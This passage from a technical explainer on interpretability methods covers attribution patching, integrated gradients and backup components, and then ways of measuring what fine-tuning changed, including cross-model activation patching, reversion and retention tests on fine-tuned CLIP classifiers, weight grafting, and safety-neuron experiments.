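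A weakness of the correction is how much compute it needs. It runs separately for each head and takes one forward and two backward passes per step, while ablating the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact total effect. Zhang and Wang correct only flagged heads, which kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But a researcher with a short list of heads to check could ablate them instead.

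The reliability score can also fail completely on a backup with a threshold. In version S, the logit is linear near the intact value, so all the second derivatives are zero. The score for H is therefore 0, the value for a perfect estimate, but the estimate is 2, ten times the true value of 0.2. Splitting the change into steps helps because some steps start below the threshold. Five steps give an estimate of 0.56, and ten give 0.32. Real activation functions are usually smooth, so a real backup would have some curvature, but there may be very little at the intact value.

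### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses many points along the way from the intact output to the replacement, and averages the gradients at all of them:

$$\text{total effect} = (o - o')^{\top}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial o}\Big|_{\,o' + t(o - o')}\,dt$$

With enough points, this equals the total effect. The average covers states in which the component is only partly ablated, so it includes the effects of backups that switch on along the way. In version S, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path, from 2 to 1.5, and -0.2 for the remaining three quarters. The average is 0.25 - 0.15 = 0.1, and multiplying it by the path length of 2 gives 0.2.

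Integrated gradients therefore measures the total effect more accurately, which corrects the overestimate in version S. But it hides H as thoroughly as an ablation does, since it does not measure what H would contribute if B did not respond.

Using ten points along the path left an error of about 41% for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, so either the path needs many more points or the error has another cause. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters. Some versions use less compute by moving many components towards their replacements at the same time. They therefore average over states in which the rest of the model is also partly corrupted, and the result may not match the effect of ablating any one component.

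In their theoretical analysis, Tanyel and Ayvaz use a single gradient, taken halfway between the two states. The resulting estimate is exact if the output is quadratic, but not if there is a threshold. In version S, the gradient at the halfway point is -0.2, which gives an estimate of -0.4.

### Scanning, then checking

Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching as a first scan. The researcher ranks all components by their estimated effects, then ablates them one at a time from the top of the list. This exposes overestimates but misses important components that the scan ranked too low. Estimates are usually better for smaller components, such as neurons and single heads, than for whole layers, because ablating smaller components changes the model less.

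To find out what the scan may have missed, one can ablate random sets of the remaining components and compare the results for sets that include a given component with those for sets that don't. This gives an upper limit on the effects of the components left out. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up, so interactions between components distort it. If each component is in a set with probability $p$, and components interact only in pairs, the expected difference for a component is its own effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others.

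That distortion could be useful for finding masked components. When H and B are both set to zero, their cross-interaction is 1.8 in either version of the toy model. With $p = 0.1$, the result for H would be 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38, almost twice its separate effect. In a real model, though, interactions with other components could easily hide such a small increase.

Real ablations of some components can also improve the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They ablate a small sample, take the median error and shift all the other estimates by that amount. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to ablate more of the components with large estimates.

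Each component's errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on a few prompts reduced the error in the components' estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79% on new prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for separate components don't show that a circuit made of those components works as a whole.

All of these checks are meant to measure the total effect, so the usual procedure misses H in both versions of the toy model. In version L, the estimate is only 0.2, so H may rank too low for the researcher to ablate it. In version S, the estimate of 2 puts H near the top, but the ablation gives 0.2, so the researcher discards H as a false positive. She can avoid this by also ranking the components by direct effect and investigating any whose direct effect is much larger than its measured total effect.

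A completely inactive backup has no direct effect, and its gradient in the intact model is zero, like that of an irrelevant component. But gradients can help once the researcher suspects a particular primary set. Gong and colleagues computed AtP\* estimates with the name movers present and again with them ablated. The change between the two identified the labelled backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.938, almost as well as conditional co-ablation. A head whose intermediate signal another head can replace may still score low on all of these lists, so that case needs path patching.

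## Measuring what a fine-tuned change does

The experiments described so far mostly measure what a component does in one model. In model diffing, the flagged component may already have been useful before fine-tuning, so an experiment has to separate its earlier effect from whatever fine-tuning added.

### The base model as the reference

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to an answer's logit in the base model (before fine-tuning) and 2.3 after fine-tuning. Zeroing the head in the fine-tuned model removes all 2.3, so most of the drop would come from the 2.0 that the head already added in the base model. Mean ablation can remove too little, because it keeps any part of the extra 0.3 that the head adds on every prompt. The natural choice is to replace the head's output with the same head's output in the base model on the same prompt, which removes exactly the 0.3 that fine-tuning added.

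In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier to recognise financial charts and looked for directions in which training had changed what the attention heads write. Removing 56 of these directions, across 41 heads, lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when they restored the base values of all the weights that determine what the heads write, although this undid far more of the training. The likely reason is that removing a direction also removes what the base model wrote along it. On average, the weights' total strength along these directions was about 28 times the part that training had added.

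### Weights, activations and features

A component's output can change because its own weights changed or because earlier components now send it a different input. If $f$ is the function that the component computes and $x$ is its input, the difference between the two models splits into two parts:

$$f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{ft}}) - f_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{base}}) = \underbrace{f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{ft}}) - f_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{ft}})}_{\text{own change}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{ft}}) - f_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{base}})}_{\text{inherited change}}$$

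Suppose a component doubles its input in the base model and triples it in the fine-tuned one, and its input rises from 1 to 1.5. The output then rises from 2 to 4.5. Restoring the component's base weights lowers the output to 3, which removes the 1.5 due to the weight change. Restoring its base activation lowers the output to 2, which also removes the 1 due to the changed input. A component whose weights never changed can therefore have a very different activation, because its input may have changed.

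*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same prompt and copies a component's output from one to the other. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82% of the time. One group of heads fetches the object's name. When Prakash and colleagues copied this group's outputs from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level.

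Copying the outputs of an earlier group of heads, which passes on the object's position, also produced a large improvement. The two improvements overlap because the fetching heads use the position signal, so their outputs in the fine-tuned models already reflect a better signal. The experiment shows where the improvement is available inside the model, but not which weights produced it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes cross-model activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect during a run.

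Researchers can also copy only part of a head's computation from one model to another. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) studies fine-tuning on the IOI task and copies each head's attention pattern, but not its values, from the fine-tuned model into the original. The heads of the original circuit then perform their functions better, so at least part of their improvement comes from changes in where they attend.

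The third option is to swap learned difference features, such as the directions that a crosscoder finds. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) starts from the base model's activation at one layer and adds only the features that seem specific to the chat model. It then runs the chat model's remaining layers on the result and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Because the later layers come from the chat model, the test shows whether the features supply the input those layers need, but not whether the features would have any effect in the base model.

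Kassem and colleagues instead added features to prompts unrelated to the training. They had fine-tuned one model on synthetic documents about a Kansas abortion amendment. Adding a single feature made this model claim that voters had approved the amendment, and subtracting it suppressed such claims. This is good evidence that the feature can produce the behaviour. But the researcher chooses how strongly to add the feature, and the fine-tuned model may never use it at that strength on its own.

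### When the two models' representations have drifted apart

All these swaps assume that a value means the same thing in both models. Suppose a head in the base model writes (2, 0), and a later component adds the first number to the answer's logit. Fine-tuning moves the signal, so that the head writes (0, 2) and the later component adds the second number instead. Both models behave the same, giving the answer a logit of 2. But copying the base head's output into the fine-tuned model lowers the logit to 0, which looks like a large effect of the change. Restoring the head's base weights has the same result. Restoring the base weights of both the head and the later component brings the logit back to 2.

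Prakash and colleagues note that the two models could have stored information in completely different ways, but that their activations turned out to be compatible. Their result supports compatibility, since mismatched activations would probably damage performance and are unlikely to raise it to the fine-tuned level. When a swap lowers performance, the cause is less clear. One check is to make the same swap on prompts where the two models already behave alike, and another is to swap unflagged components in the same layer. If these swaps do similar damage, a mismatch is probably responsible.

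A mixed model can also score outside the range between the two models it combines. *Represented but misread* (2026) copies residual-stream states between base models and their instruction-tuned versions while they process summaries of textbooks. In OLMo 2, an open language model, the base version scored -0.12 and the tuned version -0.50. Copying the tuned version's states at the positions after the text into layer 14 of the base version gave -0.59, and the reverse swap gave -0.02. Both swaps moved the score in the expected direction, but by about a quarter more than the full difference between the models. In another comparison, a base model fell to -0.48 although the tuned model itself scored -0.04. A recovery well above 100% is therefore a warning sign, but the same kind of error could also be present, and harder to notice, in a recovery of 80%.

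### Reversion and retention

Liao and colleagues restore weights in two complementary ways. Reversion starts from the fine-tuned model and restores a selected group of parameters, $G$, to their base values. Retention keeps only the updates in $G$ and restores everything else. If $A$ is accuracy, or any other score for which higher is better, the two measures are

$$\text{reversion cost} = A(\text{fine-tuned}) - A(\text{fine-tuned with } G \text{ restored})$$

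$$\text{retention recovery} = \frac{A(\text{base with } G\text{'s updates}) - A(\text{base})}{A(\text{fine-tuned}) - A(\text{base})}$$

Reversion corresponds to noising, with the base model as the donor, and retention corresponds to denoising. Like noising and denoising, reversion and retention can give very different results when updates interact.

Suppose fine-tuning makes two updates, A and C, that raise a score from 0 to 2.0.

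| Updates in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1.8 |
| C only | 1.9 |
| Both | 2.0 |

Reverting A leaves C, so it reduces the improvement by 2.0 - 1.9 = 0.1. Retaining only A recovers 1.8/2.0, or 90% of the improvement. The interaction term, 2.0 - 1.8 - 1.9 + 0 = -1.7, accounts for the whole difference between these two effects of A, 1.8 and 0.1. A researcher who ran only the reversion test might dismiss A as a false positive, and one who ran only the retention test might credit it with nearly the whole change. Reverting A and C together reduces the improvement by 2.0, compared with 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for the two separate reversions.

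With only two updates, A and C, retaining A is the same as reverting C. In general, retaining a group of updates means reverting all the others, so each retention result is also the result of reverting those other updates jointly.

### Five fine-tuned image classifiers

Liao and colleagues applied both measures to CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest class description. They fine-tuned the last six image-processing layers and kept the class descriptions fixed. In four of the five settings, they trained a large version of CLIP to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts, 102 kinds of flower, 10 kinds of land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) or 100 kinds of aircraft. The fifth setting used a smaller version on the flowers.

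They divided the updates mainly into three groups: the value and output weights of the attention heads, which determine what a head copies and writes; the query and key weights, which determine where it attends; and the MLP layers. The table gives the accuracy lost by reverting updates, in percentage points, and the share of the accuracy gain that is retained.

| Setting | Accuracy before and after | Value-output: reversion cost | Value-output: retention | MLP: reversion cost | MLP: retention |
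|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% to 98.5% | 0.0 | 80.8% | 1.4 | 98.9% |
| Flowers | 78.7% to 99.0% | 1.5 | 54.7% | 5.0 | 86.2% |
| Satellite images | 47.0% to 97.7% | 1.0 | 86.9% | 2.4 | 96.0% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% to 74.3% | 6.1 | 42.8% | 12.7 | 68.2% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% to 97.4% | 3.0 | 43.8% | 12.4 | 80.8% |

Reverting the value-output updates lowered accuracy on the charts by 0.000, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 points in either direction. Two further training runs gave almost the same result. But a model with only those updates got 82.2% of the charts right, compared with 13.6% for the base model. Liao and colleagues had predicted that keeping only these updates would recover at most a quarter of the improvement, but they recovered more than that in all five settings.

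The contrast is weaker for aircraft, where reverting the value-output updates lowered the score by 6.1 points and reverting the MLP updates lowered it by 12.7. The fine-tuned model also makes the most mistakes in this setting, so it has the least margin to absorb a loss.

Query-key retention recovered between 13% and 35% of the gain. Since it restores nearly everything else, it also shows what happens when the researcher reverts the value-output and MLP updates together. The table converts those results into costs and compares them with the sum of the two separate costs. (The joint edit also restores the updates to layer normalisation, which recovered none of the gain on their own.)

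| Setting | Two separate costs, added | Cost of reverting both together |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 1.4 | 56.3 |
| Flowers | 6.5 | 16.2 |
| Satellite images | 3.4 | 32.8 |
| Aircraft | 18.8 | 35.2 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 15.4 | 24.0 |

On the charts, the two groups seem almost unnecessary when tested separately, but reverting them together loses about two thirds of what the model learned.

Retention needs a control, because almost any large set of updates might recover some of the improvement. Liao and colleagues kept ten random sets of weight changes, each with as many weights per layer as the value-output group, or about a sixth of the total. The random sets recovered on average between 26% and 61% of the improvement in loss, depending on the setting. The value-output weights recovered between 48% and 82%, and beat all ten random sets in every setting. The choice of weights matters,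 but in some settings a random set can also recover 50%. The control matches only the number of weights, not how much training had changed them.

Liao and colleagues then checked whether the two retained models fix the same mistakes. The share of the base model's errors that both models corrected was 79% for charts, 81% for satellite images and 25% for aircraft. Some overlap is inevitable when each model corrects most of the errors, and the overlap on charts was only 1.8 points higher than it would have been if the corrections were independent. For aircraft it was 11.4 points higher, although some images may be easier for both models.

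### What accuracy hides

Accuracy measures only whether the right class scores highest. Suppose the base model scores the right class 2 below the highest-scoring wrong class, a margin of −2, and two updates each add 3 to that margin. The margin is then +1 with either update alone and +4 with both. Reverting either update does not reduce accuracy, and keeping only one recovers all of it, even though their contributions to the margin add up.

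The margins in the CLIP study suggest that this explains much of the result. Reverting the value-output updates lowered the average margin in all five settings. On the charts, it fell by a fifth, from 7.58 to 6.06, while accuracy stayed the same. Reverting the MLP updates removed about two thirds of the margin but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Keeping only the value-output updates recovered 81% of the accuracy gain on the charts, but only 28% of the margin gain.

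If the three groups contributed separately, their retention recoveries would add up to about 100%. The table gives the actual sums, calculated from the study's figures.

| Setting | Accuracy | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 213% | 220% | 112% |
| Flowers | 161% | 175% | 96% |
| Satellite images | 218% | 227% | 93% |
| Aircraft | 130% | 144% | 84% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 138% | 145% | 96% |

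When effects are measured by margin, the sums are fairly close to 100%, so most of the apparent redundancy disappears. Interactions of opposite sign could still cancel in these sums, and the 84% for aircraft suggests that some updates work better together.

Liao and colleagues point out that the contrast on charts and satellite images also appears in the loss, a continuous measure. Reverting the value-output updates had no clear effect on the loss in either setting, but retaining them recovered 75% and 82% of its improvement. However, the loss changes little once it is near zero. With a single rival class, a margin of 7.6 gives a loss of about 0.0005 and a margin of 6.1 gives about 0.002, so even a substantial fall in the margin barely changes the loss. In the other three settings, the same reversion clearly raised the loss, most of all for aircraft.

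The study therefore shows that different updates can correct the same mistakes, which Liao and colleagues call operational redundancy. It does not establish self-repair, in which later components change what they contribute in response to the reversion. Liao and colleagues note that later components remain free to compensate, but they did not freeze those components or measure their outputs before and after the reversion. Their results also come from only one training method and one family of image classifiers.

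### Evidence from language models

The closest experiments in language models swap weights at only some positions in the text. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented facts about which actors starred in a film together. They gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and used the fine-tuned weights only while processing chosen tokens. They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

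Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy close to zero, like the base model's. In some models and sentences, using them in one of the two places was enough for good performance. In those cases, the model can either attach the new fact to the actor's name early on or retrieve it just before answering.

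An update that one model needs can be replaceable in another, even when both were trained on the same facts. Reverting the update at only the last token brought accuracy close to zero in three of the models, but GPT-2 XL remained much more accurate. Nief and colleagues suspect that tokens between the actor's name and the last token can retrieve the fact from the name and pass it on.

Weight swaps can also lead to different conclusions from ablation. In earlier experiments, knocking out attention damaged factual recall more than knocking out MLP layers did. Nief and colleagues found that the MLP layers and the attention output weights at the last token were nearly enough to supply a new fact, if the model already had attention suited to the task. These results are compatible if the model needs attention to recall any fact, but learning a new one mainly changes other weights.

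Mixing old and fine-tuned weights sometimes made the models put most of their probability on common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues suggest that a blend of old and new features leaves the model uncertain. If a model fails to produce the new fact when only some fine-tuned weights are retained, the cause may therefore be the mixture rather than the absence of the fact from those weights.

Activation swaps give clearer numbers for safety training, a change that matters in practice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models on conversations and then on examples of harmless replies. In each model, they selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations differed most before and after the safety training. While the model from before safety training wrote a reply, they replaced those neurons' activations at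 every token with the safety-trained model's. A separate model scored the replies for harm, with lower scores for safer replies. The last column applies the retention formula to their scores on one set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Share of neurons copied | Before safety training | With copied activations | After safety training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.7% | -2.4 | -12.0 | -11.8 | 102% |
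| Mistral | 4.4% | -7.6 | -13.3 | -13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | -8.2 | -12.6 | -13.6 | 81% |

On three other sets of prompts, the same calculation gives recoveries of 67% to 104%. Copying activations from an equal number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. Copying the selected neurons' activations can therefore transfer most of the safety improvement to a model that lacks it. But these experiments only put the new activations into the earlier models. They did not test whether restoring the old activations in the safety-trained model would make it unsafe. The copied activations also include changes inherited from earlier layers.

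Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of drift by choosing a training method that only multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor, so the neurons keep their meanings. They did not test ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They found about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both safety and helpfulness. Replacing these neurons' activations with those of a model trained to be helpful made the safety-trained models more helpful but less safe. Testing a change on one behaviour could therefore miss its effect on another.

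### Matching measurements to questions

A researcher with a flagged component may be asking several questions at once, and no single swap answers all of them.

| Question | Measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour now depend on the change? | Reversion, scored by a continuous measure such as the margin | Other updates or later components may make up the loss |
| Can the change produce the behaviour? | Retention, compared with random sets of updates of equal size | The change may need other updates to work |
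| What does the component now write? | Difference in its direct effect between the two models | This misses work done through later components |
| Did the change originate in this component? | Restoring its weights, then separately its activation | The two models' representations may not match |
| Does something else cover for it? | Reversion with later components frozen, or together with other updates | Later components may cancel the change instead of covering for it |

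For the third question, the researcher projects the component's output onto the answer's direction in each model and subtracts:

$$\text{change in direct effect} = \frac{u_{\text{ft}}\cdot o_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}} - \frac{u_{\text{base}}\cdot o_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{base}}}$$

As before, $u$ is the answer's direction, $o$ is the component's output, and $s$ is the normalisation's divisor. If fine-tuning also changed the unembedding matrix or the normalisation, using the fine-tuned model's $u$ and $s$ in both terms isolates the change in the component's output.

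To measure how much later components compensate for the loss of a fine-tuned change, the researcher restores the component's base output in the fine-tuned model twice, once with all later components frozen and once with them free. If the margin falls by 0.30 in the first run and by 0.02 in the second, later components compensate for 0.28 of the drop. Restoring the output in steps then helps to show whether they take over when the change is removed or were already cancelling it. The researcher can do this by replacing the output with $o_{\text{base}} + t\,(o_{\text{ft}} - o_{\text{base}})$ and lowering $t$ from 1 to 0, which keeps each intermediate output between those of the two models.

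Joint reversion can reveal compensation only by components that fine-tuning changed. Restoring the weights of an unchanged component does nothing, because they already have their base values. If such a component compensates for a reverted change, the researcher can find it by ablating it together with the reversion, as in the conditional co-ablation of Gong and colleagues, with the reverted change in place of the primary set.

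### When a change is inconsequential

The model classifies the charts just as accurately without the value-output updates, but these updates add 1.5 to the margin and can produce most of the accuracy gain on their own. Reverting only these updates will therefore not remove the model's ability to read charts. If someone removes the MLP updates, the remaining ability will depend heavily on the value-output updates.

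To call a flagged change inconsequential, a researcher needs to find small effects in several tests, not only when reverting it alone. Reverting it should barely move a continuous measure, both with later components free to change and with them frozen. Retaining it should recover no more than retaining a random set of updates of the same size. Reverting it together with other flagged updates should have no larger effect than reverting those updates without it.

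"Small" also needs to be defined before the test, relative to the total effect of fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues used a limit of five percentage points of accuracy, which is about 6% of the model's gain on the charts but about a quarter of its gain on the flowers. The whole confidence interval should fall within the limit, since a noisy experiment can easily fail to detect a real effect.

The conclusion holds only for the kinds of input tested. The test inputs must include prompts on which the two models behave differently, such as those with a phrase that triggers the new behaviour. Otherwise there is no change to explain, and the retention formula divides by a number close to zero. The researcher should look at individual prompts as well as the average, and at behaviours that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. A defensible finding might be that reverting a head, alone or with the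 other flagged heads, changes the margin by less than 2% of the fine-tuning effect on a stated set of medical questions. This finding would not apply to the head's effect on the model's legal advice.
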